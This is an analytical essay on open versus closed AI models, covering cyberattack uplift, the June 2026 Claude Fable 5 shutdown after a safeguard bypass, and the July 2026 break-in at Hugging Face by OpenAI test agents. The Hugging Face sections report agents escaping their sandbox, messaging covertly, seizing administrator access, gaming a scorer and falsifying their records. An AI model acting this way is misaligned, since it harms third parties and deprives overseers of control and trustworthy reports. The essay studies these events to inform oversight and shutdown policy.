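Benchmarks usually give every model the computing power and software it needs, but attackers have to find their own. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, six times as many as gpt-oss-120b. If it were compressed as tightly as OpenAI compressed gpt-oss-120b, its weights would take up roughly 364 gibibytes and need at least five 80 GB chips to hold them. Mozilla estimates that the best model that can run on a single server is ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and that the best one that can run on a single chip is 23 points below. The gap is therefore much wider than four months for a lone attacker with one good graphics card.

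He can rent computing power instead, and then the open model is often cheaper. AISI put the cost of a long run in its simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. He could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Opus run. More tries can make up for some lack of ability, though not if every run gets stuck at the same step. Renting also means opening an account with a hosting company, which may notice what he is doing.

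Software built around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* describes a test in which the security company Semgrep had models look for places where a website lets one user open another user's data. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, ahead of two setups using Anthropic's Claude Code at 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored between 53% and 61%. A skilled group that can build such tools gets more from an open model than its plain score suggests, but a beginner may get less, because he doesn't know which results to trust or what to try next.

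Some scores also overstate what a model can do. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after being told not to, which let it reach correct answers. A model that succeeds by recalling a published solution will do less well against a flaw nobody has written about.

An open model can also be more dangerous than a closed one with the same benchmark score, because nobody can suspend a private copy and its user can retrain it for a particular task. CAISI tested how well GLM-5.2's refusals hold up against prompts designed to get past them, and cautioned that people who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards whatever the result. This raises *q*, the open model's relative success in the last section's formula, perhaps above what its benchmark scores imply.

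The same features attract honest users. Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds open models, argues in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, that openness supports scientific understanding, which helps safety, and keeps a few companies from controlling a powerful technology. Those are reasons to accept some extra risk, whether or not an open model is as dangerous as a closed one with the same score.

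### What the lead is worth

Suppose open models match each new ability of closed models after *L* months. During those months attackers have no substitute, so withdrawing the closed model would prevent nearly all the harm done with the new ability. Once an open model catches up, the sceptic's argument begins to apply to that ability, but by then closed models may have gained another. If they gain a new dangerous ability more often than once every *L* months, they always have at least one that no open model has.

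A delay followed by the same harm is worth something, since people are spared for a while, but it is worth much more if defenders use it to reduce the harm that comes later. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for this reason. Say that defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws in important software each month, and that attackers do damage in proportion to the number still open. After *L* months, (1 − *f*)ᴸ of the flaws remain. Compared with a world in which attackers had the new ability from the first day, the lead prevents this share of the damage:

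**1 − (1 − *f*)ᴸ**

Mythos Preview is an example of such a lead. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that those defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, so the head start lasted about four or five months. Its value depends on how many of those flaws software makers had fixed by then. The number found doesn't show that, because someone still has to confirm each flaw, report it and write a fix, which users then have to install.

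The next table applies three repair rates to 10,000 flaws. The rates are illustrations, not estimates. The two leads are the low and high ends of AISI's range.

| Flaws repaired each month | Still open after 4 months | Damage prevented | Still open after 7 months | Damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9,224 | 8% | 8,681 | 13% |
| 10% | 6,561 | 34% | 4,783 | 52% |
| 30% | 2,401 | 76% | 824 | 92% |

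A lead of four or even seven months does little good if defenders repair only 2% of flaws a month. Defenders who repair 30% a month fix more in four months than those who repair 10% a month fix in seven. A closed developer that wants its restrictions to matter therefore has reason to help repair flaws as well as find them.

These percentages are probably too high for any given repair rate, because attackers with an open model may find flaws that the defenders missed. If only half the damage would have come through flaws the defenders had found, the lead prevents half as much damage.

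Publishing a repair can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Anthropic's team gave a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model combined the two flaws into a working attack, which Kumari reports took eight hours of machine time, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. Anyone who hadn't installed the repairs would have been exposed to such an attack. The formula should therefore count a flaw as repaired only when users have installed the repair.

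The calculation also assumes that the closed model's safeguards hold for the whole lead. Any attacker who gets past them early waits less than *L* months. Defenders also keep working after the open model arrives. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, and it is available to the many defenders Anthropic never invited into Glasswing. If repairs speed up after its release, defenders' early start prevents less damage in total, though still the same share of the damage.

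An open developer can create a short lead itself by delaying the release of its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai gave selected partners access first. Gabriel Wagner, who researches AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. If defenders repair 10% of flaws a month, a two-week delay prevents only about 5% of the damage.

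### Whether anyone uses the time

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the lead is valuable against open models that turn against people. He considers that threat limited and worries more about misuse by criminals. He puts the closed models about six months ahead and expects them to stay there. If developers can make the closed models safe, he argues, those models will have six months to warn people about the dangerous open models that are coming, prepare for them and work out a strategy. He adds that the balance between attack and defence would favour the defenders even after those six months.

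The argument depends heavily on that "if", and Alexander writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI, meaning how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. His six-month figure is also at the upper end of what researchers measured in 2026. With four months, the closed models would have a third less time.

The same essay gives a good reason to think most of the lead will be wasted. Alexander concludes from the attacks of 11 September 2001, COVID and the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that people hate paying to prepare for a disaster but are eager to act, even to overreact, once one has happened. A government that behaves this way would let the months pass without preparing. Alexander finds this tolerable where the danger is from criminals, because he expects a small disaster to come before a large one. He reasons that AI will make an anthrax attack twice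 as deadly before it makes one a thousand times as deadly, and that two deaths would be enough to bring on a ban. But he concedes that bioterrorists are rare and AI is improving fast, so there might be no small attack as a warning.

His reasoning has a gap that matters more for open models than for closed ones. A government that panics after an attack with an open model can forbid the next release, but it can't recall the model the attackers used. If the first attack comes through a closed model, the developer can stop that model within hours, and the government has the rest of the lead to act before an open model can be used for the same kind of attack. A society that only reacts therefore needs its warnings to come from closed models, while most of the lead remains.

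Alexander's pessimism also fits some defenders better than others. The companies in Project Glasswing started looking for flaws without needing a law or a disaster to prompt them, and a large software maker can send repairs directly to its users. A hospital running old equipment is closer to the public he describes, because it bears the cost and disruption of updating now and benefits only if somebody would have attacked it. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic protections, but they can still choose not to. The repair rate *f* could easily be 30% a month at the software maker and 2% at the hospital, in which case the same four months would prevent three-quarters of the damage at the software maker and less than a tenth at the hospital.

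## Misuse: what the June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 shows

A closed model's lead over open models protects people only if withdrawing the model keeps its abilities from those who would misuse them. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for about 18 days, while other models that could do much of the same work, some of them open, stayed available. Anthropic was obeying a government order. It thought the order was mistaken, partly because people could get the same help elsewhere, as a sceptic would argue.

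### Three days of service, then an order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public, with filters that blocked most work related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted defenders in Project Glasswing.

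Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models on its cloud, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the matter with White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else.

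The two sides describe the next day differently. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no further details. The written order followed that evening. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026) that it came from the Commerce Department.

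The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans, which it was able to do in under five hours.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council of science advisers, gave the administration's reasons the next day. He said the government had warned Anthropic about the bypass, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and the administration had then issued the order "reluctantly", Tom's Hardware reported. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm. It argued that if the government recalled models for such findings, no leading developer could release a new model.

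Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the two accounts can't both be true and that the public can't tell which one is. In both accounts, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and it didn't do so until it had a legal order. Anthropic could have shut the model down at any time, but judged the danger too small to justify a shutdown.

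The government restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the filter blocks the technique Amazon found. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable was in "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

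### The security experts' letter

The best-known case against the order is an open letter dated 14 June. Its organiser was Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, who now works at Corridor, a startup that sells AI security products. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported over 40 signatories that evening, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

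The signatories called the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, Amazon had only got Fable to review code for security problems, which defenders do every day. They wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, an open model from Moonshot, could do the same. They concluded that the order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".

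Anthropic later published test results that support the point about substitutes. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration as Fable, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model from 2025. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results. But if they are right, an open model could already do what prompted the order, as the sceptic's second premise holds.

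Fable's filters sent requests about hacking to Opus 4.8, so attackers who did not hide their purpose were getting their answers from Opus 4.8 before the shutdown and could keep using it afterwards. The shutdown could affect only attackers whose requests got past the filters.

The letter's claim about defenders is harder to accept. SC Media reported that Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security startup, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". If Kimi is as useful to an attacker as Fable is, it should be as useful to a defender too, and defenders would have lost little in the shutdown. Edgard Capdevielle, who runs the security company Nozomi Networks, offers a way to reconcile the statements: policy restricts defenders but not attackers. For example, a hospital's rules might forbid it to send its code to an unapproved model, while a criminal can use any model.

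Defenders in Project Glasswing also lost Mythos 5, which attackers had never had. But the defenders were held up by fixing flaws, not finding them. Krikorian reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6%. With so many known flaws left to fix, defenders can manage for a couple of weeks without a better way to find more, though they may miss the model's help in writing repairs.

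### What the government could say in reply

The government has a better argument than the one based on Amazon's finding. Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so somebody who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. Other models can reproduce Amazon's results, but that doesn't show that they could replace Mythos 5.

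The order's critics concede much of this. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing working attacks. He told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. Krikorian points out that in a simulated attack run by AISI, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three of ten. He adds that neither this result nor the new Chinese models prove that other models match Mythos. GPT-5.5 is also closed, so OpenAI could have withdrawn it.

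In June, then, the sceptic's second premise held for what Amazon's researchers had obtained, but probably not for what a complete bypass would have provided. GLM-5.3, the open model that came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's tests, did not come out until two months later. The shutdown makes most sense as a precaution against someone later finding a complete bypass. Anthropic knew of none on 30 June, but on the day of the order it had written that people would probably find one eventually.

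Krikorian grants that an export control can gain time, "which is worth something". The repair formula from the last section gives a rough estimate of how much. In the worst case, attackers would have broken all of Fable's safeguards on 12 June, and the shutdown made them wait 18 days. If defenders repair 10% of flaws a month, that delay prevents about 6% of the damage. It prevents about 1% if they repair 2% a month, and about 19% if they repair 30%. Even these figures assume that repairs continue at the same speed, but the order took Mythos 5 away from some of the people doing them.

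Stamos's own proposal depends on such a lead. He wanted the government to restrict a model only if it could build complete working attacks. He expected that within a year open Chinese models would be well past Mythos and such a rule would look silly, but he thought models with that ability were worth worrying about until then.

### Did misusers know of an alternative?

The shutdown also allows a test of the three conditions that Williams and colleagues set for two equally capable models: misusers know of the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both.

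The shutdown probably helped misusers learn about alternatives, because people who argued against it kept naming them. Anthropic's statement named GPT-5.5 on the first evening, and Stamos's letter added Kimi two days later. Z.ai then released its open model GLM-5.2 during the shutdown. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post about the shutdown's effect on Anthropic's business, traces how news of GLM-5.2 spread from programmers' forums to Reuters, the New York Times and CNBC within 16 days, as a story about China filling the gap left by the order.

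An attacker gains more from knowing that a model can do a particular job than from knowing that it exists. On the day GLM-5.2 came out, Stamos said that nobody had yet published tests of its security abilities, but he was sure it could produce everything Amazon had got from Fable. An attacker who believed him had a free alternative within four days of the order. A developer that withdrew a model quietly would give attackers less guidance.

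### Was switching cheap?

Programmers found it easy to switch models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 during its three days of service. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can label a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) with the model that helped write it. While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of these developers' labelled pull requests listed it. During the shutdown, 0.9% listed Fable 5 and 74.6% listed Opus 4.8.

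The change hardly affected their work. Each developer opened 4.8 pull requests a day, labelled or not, before Fable's release and 5.0 during the shutdown. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had worked with Opus 4.8 but never with Fable. She estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 1.4 points to a rise of 4.3, so the true effect could easily be zero.

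If attackers were like these programmers, *q*, the substitute's relative success in the misuse formula, would be close to 1, but there are good reasons to think they are not. Well over 90% of the pull requests were merged even before Fable existed, so a better model had little room to raise that figure. In a sample of 2,019, the programmer who wrote the request was also the one who merged it 95% of the time, so a merge mostly shows that the programmer was satisfied. Hua also suspects that developers hand over work that the older model could already do. Someone attacking a well-defended system may be working at the limit of what any model can do, where the difference between Fable and Opus 4.8 would matter more.

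The developers also moved to another closed model, from the same company and inside the same tool. This is the easiest kind of switch, and Anthropic could have prevented it by withdrawing Opus 4.8 as well. The sceptic's argument is about people who move to an open model that nobody can withdraw. Because Hua identifies models by Claude Code's labels, her figures can't show how many developers moved to an open model.

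*Quantitative Analysis* comes closer. It uses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programs reach hundreds of models from different developers. Traffic is measured in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Week in June 2026 | All traffic (trillions of tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share | DeepSeek's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% |
| 9–15 (Fable released and withdrawn) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% |
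| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% |

Much of the traffic that GLM gained after the shutdown would probably have come anyway. The blog post concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost, but its daily figures show no rush to GLM when Fable's users lost their model. In the three days after the shutdown, an older model, GLM-5.1, handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens a day, less than its usual 63 billion or so. (That usual figure is nearly 2% of all traffic, so the zeros in the table can't be quite right.) GLM's traffic then jumped to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2.

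Anthropic's losses are also too small to explain most of GLM's traffic. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, when GLM was handling about 2.1 trillion a week. Even if all of that lost traffic had gone to GLM, it would account for only 15% of GLM's total. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share as the market grew, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens a week, which is still less than half of what GLM handled. OpenRouter's figures leave out anyone who downloaded an open model and ran it privately, as a careful criminal might.

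Switching away from Fable was easier than usual because it had been available so briefly. Stamos told Hendrix that most companies can't automatically fall back on another provider's model, and that those that can have rarely tested doing so. If the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8 instead, he said, company systems would have gone down all over the world. Criminals had also had only three days to build anything around Fable. A gang that had spent a year adapting its software to one closed model would lose more by switching.

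### Would two models have helped more than one?

Williams and colleagues doubt the third condition most because models have different strengths. An attacker might use a closed model for difficult programming that looks innocent and an open one for the steps the closed model refuses. Withdrawing the closed model would then weaken the attacker, who would still have the open one.

In June, however, he could have replaced Fable with Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 and lost only the difference in capability. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests models on repairs to real software, Anthropic reported 80.0% for Fable and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. An attacker with difficult enough programming work would notice that gap. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to withdraw several models at once to end such partnerships altogether.

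### Whether attacks fell

Pull requests and tokens don't measure crime, so to find out whether the shutdown prevented any attacks, a researcher would have to compare the number of attacks made with AI before, during and after it. But Fable had been available for only three days, too short for many people to plan and carry out an attack with it. GLM-5.2 arrived four days after the order, so a rise in attacks during the rest of June could have come from the new model rather than from criminals who had lost Fable.

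There was also no control group, because every attacker lost Fable at the same moment. Hua addressed this by comparing against programmers who had worked with Opus 4.8 all along, but nobody has a list of attackers who did the same. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study bypasses, so it could perhaps check whether the accounts it was concerned about continued their activity with Opus 4.8, and how successfully, but it could not follow those that left for an open model.

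The government's role makes the episode a poor guide to what a developer could achieve by itself. Anthropic had no time to warn its customers, and it spent the shutdown arguing that Fable was safe and that other models were just as capable of what Amazon had found Fable could do. A developer acting on its own evidence could suspend the suspicious accounts first, keep vetted defenders connected, and avoid publicizing the alternatives. Such a withdrawal might well be less disruptive than this one and prevent more misuse.

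### A scale for the next bypass

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The draft has four criteria: how much a bypass adds to what people can already do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find out about it. Existing tools include weaker AI models, so the first criterion is the same marginal comparison the sceptic makes, and Amazon's finding would score low on it.

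The scores will fall as open models improve. A bypass that exposed everything Mythos 5 can do would have scored very high on the first criterion in June. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the same bypass would have scored lower, even if it enabled just as much damage. The other three criteria limit this effect, since a broad, simple and widely known bypass would still score high on them. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but has not set a score at which it would withdraw the model.

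## Loss of control: when the danger is the developer's own model

Attackers who lost Fable 5 in June could turn to another model. But when a model acts against its developer's instructions, there may be nobody who wants the harm and would look for another model to cause it. The closed model's failure is just as harmful even if a rival's open model is equally capable.

Williams and colleagues think that when a developer relaxes its safeguards, the total risk is even less likely to stay the same here than in cases of misuse. Each additional model brings its own chance of failure, and the models might also interact. If several escaped, they could accidentally amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them. If models can help one another misbehave, a rival's model makes the switch more valuable, rather than less as the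 sceptic argues, because stopping one model also removes the help it would have given the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could attack software. Each agent was supposed to work alone on a virtual computer with no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most of the world's open models. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions in the attack, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026).

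Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face. Most of the damage came from agents running an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

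The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers but wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they got them. The break-in therefore couldn't have improved their scores, and it didn't serve any purpose of OpenAI's either.

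The value of a shutdown switch doesn't depend on whether OpenAI's agents acted of their own volition. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that they did, and that may be right. But OpenAI had not told them to attack Hugging Face, and stopping them in time would have prevented the attack either way. The incident also doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' narrower definition of loss of control, because OpenAI regained control.

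| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One internal team noticed |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software server | Investigated an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
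| 8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Did not detect it |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | Took administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Investigated an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | Connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–29 July | | Shut down the research model and its relatives |

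### What the shutdown achieved

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the production break-in to connect it to its own agents. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack, which is how the companies discovered they were investigating the same incident.

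By then the attack had been over for a week. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* says Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, but don't know why. Either way, OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any point in the attack but didn't, because it did not know the attack was happening.

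The shutdown did help OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that from 13 July the agents had turned back to the company's internal network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. After the alert on 19 July, staff stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. On 20 July they cut off the test computers' access to outside networks. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away the weights, but it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

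An earlier, partial shutdown had failed. On 5 July OpenAI took the overloaded server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, which also wiped their message board. It resumed testing two days later with the same models, and by 8 July the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, and OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Cleaning the server removed the agents' tools but did not change the model's behaviour. A developer that stops a model for this reason has to correct it, or at least contain it better, before restarting it.

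The incident also offers some evidence for the interaction that Williams and colleagues fear. Agents running two different models shared the message board. On 19 July, agents running a third model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. All three models belonged to OpenAI and shared its servers, so the case doesn't show how easily models from rival companies could exchange material. But the July agents also kept files on an outside storage service, so models would not necessarily have to belong to the same company to do so.

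### The switch and the alarm

A switch is worth no more than the detection that triggers it. Let *d* be the probability that the developer notices the misbehaviour, *a* the probability that staff then stop the model, and *r* the share of the harm still to come when they do. Even if the switch itself works perfectly, the expected share of the harm it prevents is

***d* × *a* × *r***

With illustrative values of 80%, 75% and 50%, the switch prevents 30% of the harm. At Hugging Face, *r* was zero, so how well OpenAI's switch worked made no difference.

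The agents gained administrator access across several of Hugging Face's server clusters in under 13 hours, as Willison notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI took nine days to identify them, about 17 times as long. It has since told its staff to pause the activity behind any of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the alert came near the start of a 13-hour attack, such a pause could prevent most of it.

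OpenAI had already built monitors before July that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably too favorable to the monitors, because OpenAI made it after the attack, when it knew what to look for and had improved its monitoring accordingly.

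An alarm would not have been enough by itself either. On 27 June a monitoring tool did raise an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the software server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. So *d* was high that day, but *a* turned out to be zero. Stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since the agents responsible belonged to later tests and used a different flaw. But with a longer investigation, OpenAI could have learned two weeks before the break-in that its agents were working together.

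Misbehaving models can also weaken detection. The 956 secrets included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents looked for ways to alter the records of their actions, again because they assumed the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the records evaluated, though only on a small scale. A developer that relies on such records may therefore overestimate *d*.

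Most of what is public about the alerts and the shutdown comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the company responded or how its agents got into its internal network. They had over a thousand very long records to read, and gave much of the work to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They write that, except where noted in the report, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

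OpenAI isn't the only developer with this problem. Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reported. Similar failures at three developers suggest a shared cause, such as how they train or test their models. Hugging Face would still have been better off without its break-in, even though other developers' models hacked systems elsewhere.

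### Why closed developers may be the more urgent danger

The July agents were running in internal tests, so withdrawing a product from customers, as Anthropic did in June, would not have stopped them. OpenAI also found that running the agents with ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could reduce their tendency to attack its infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. A closed model may therefore be most dangerous before release, when its developer is testing it without those protections.

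*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar argument. The writer, who discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, is most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors until nobody can contain them. The post argues that open models are not intelligent enough to do this and cannot work independently for long enough, and that the people who download them lack the enormous computing power that AI research requires. The leading developers have it, and the models they use internally are far ahead of open ones at AI research. The post adds that this gap is probably widening, and cites METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

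The employer's interest is a reason to check the argument, but much of it holds up. Estimates of the gap can miss models that developers keep to themselves, such as OpenAI's research model. Scott Alexander, who has no objection to banning open models eventually, makes a similar point about computing power in the essay on Astral Codex Ten. He and others opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because they expected anyone with an open model could become a leading developer. In practice, people can use an open model but can't improve on it at the frontier.

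The argument is weaker for accidents like the one at Hugging Face. Breaking into a company takes far less computing power than training a new model, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. Someone far from the frontier of AI research could then cause the same kind of accident by giving such a model an impossible task and an internet connection.

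If danielms is right about self-improvement, the most important switch is the one that stops a developer's internal work, including training. Other developers still have that switch after one of them publishes an open model. But danielms doubts that developers will use it voluntarily, and wants governments to force them to stop developing more advanced models.

### Whether the switch only postpones the danger

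Even if a closed developer catches and stops every dangerous model it builds, open models will reach the same capability some months later (four to seven months in hacking, according to a UK government estimate reported by The Decoder), and then the danger will come from copies nobody can recall. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models* makes this objection to closed developers' safety training, arguing that it offers little defence against loss of control in open models because many of their developers include few safeguards and users can train away the rest. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* criticises forecasts in which everything depends on how one or two leading developers and governments handle their closed models.

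For harms that add up, "only postpones" is wrong. Imagine that a closed model would cause one break-in a month, and that an open model arrives after four months and also causes one a month. Over a year that makes 12 break-ins from the closed model and 8 from the open one. If the closed developer stops its model at the start, the 8 still happen but the 12 do not. A delay of four months would have spared only 4 victims. (The numbers are made up, and the sum assumes that the closed model's customers don't give the open model more to do.)

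The objection is much stronger for a catastrophe that can happen only once. If an open model would cause it four months later, shutting down the developer's model only delays it by four months. But this assumes that an open model with the same capability will fail in the same way. About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack, and some wrote that it was unethical. If agents in the same test can behave so differently, equally capable models from different developers might too.

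The other developer's model might also behave worse. The safety company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat on a task by exploiting loopholes, the habit OpenAI blames for the July attack. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. But keeping the weights private evidently doesn't prevent cheating, since two closed models also did badly. Grok 4.7 from xAI cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test covers 25 scenarios, so even the low scores are weak evidence about what a model would do over several days with a task it can't solve.

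Alexander replies that well-aligned closed systems could use their lead to warn people and help them prepare. The Gray Swan figures suggest that some closed models may be better suited to this than the open models that follow them. But a developer would have to know that its systems were trustworthy before relying on their advice, and in July OpenAI took more than a week to find out what its agents had done. The ability to shut down a model supports Alexander's reply in one way, because a developer that discovers a fault can stop the model, correct it and use the corrected version while the lead lasts.

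People can also use the time to improve upcoming open models. OpenAI has publicly attributed the July attack partly to training that rewarded cheating and tasks that gave agents no acceptable way to give up. A developer about to publish its weights can check for the same faults, but needs to do so before release because users can ignore later corrections. Developers don't have to check, and those with the most careless training may be the least interested in doing so.

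### What open models offer safety research

Open models may also make loss of control less likely. A researcher with a model's weights can study the calculations inside it, train it to misbehave and test whether a monitor notices. Researchers who reach a closed model only through an API can do little of this. Wijk and colleagues read the July agents' unedited reasoning because OpenAI invited them, and OpenAI limited how much of it they could quote. Researchers can investigate an open model without an invitation. Their work could lead to the better detection that OpenAI lacked in July. Open models also let more people see for themselves what AI can do, which may persuade governments to take the risk of a takeover seriously.

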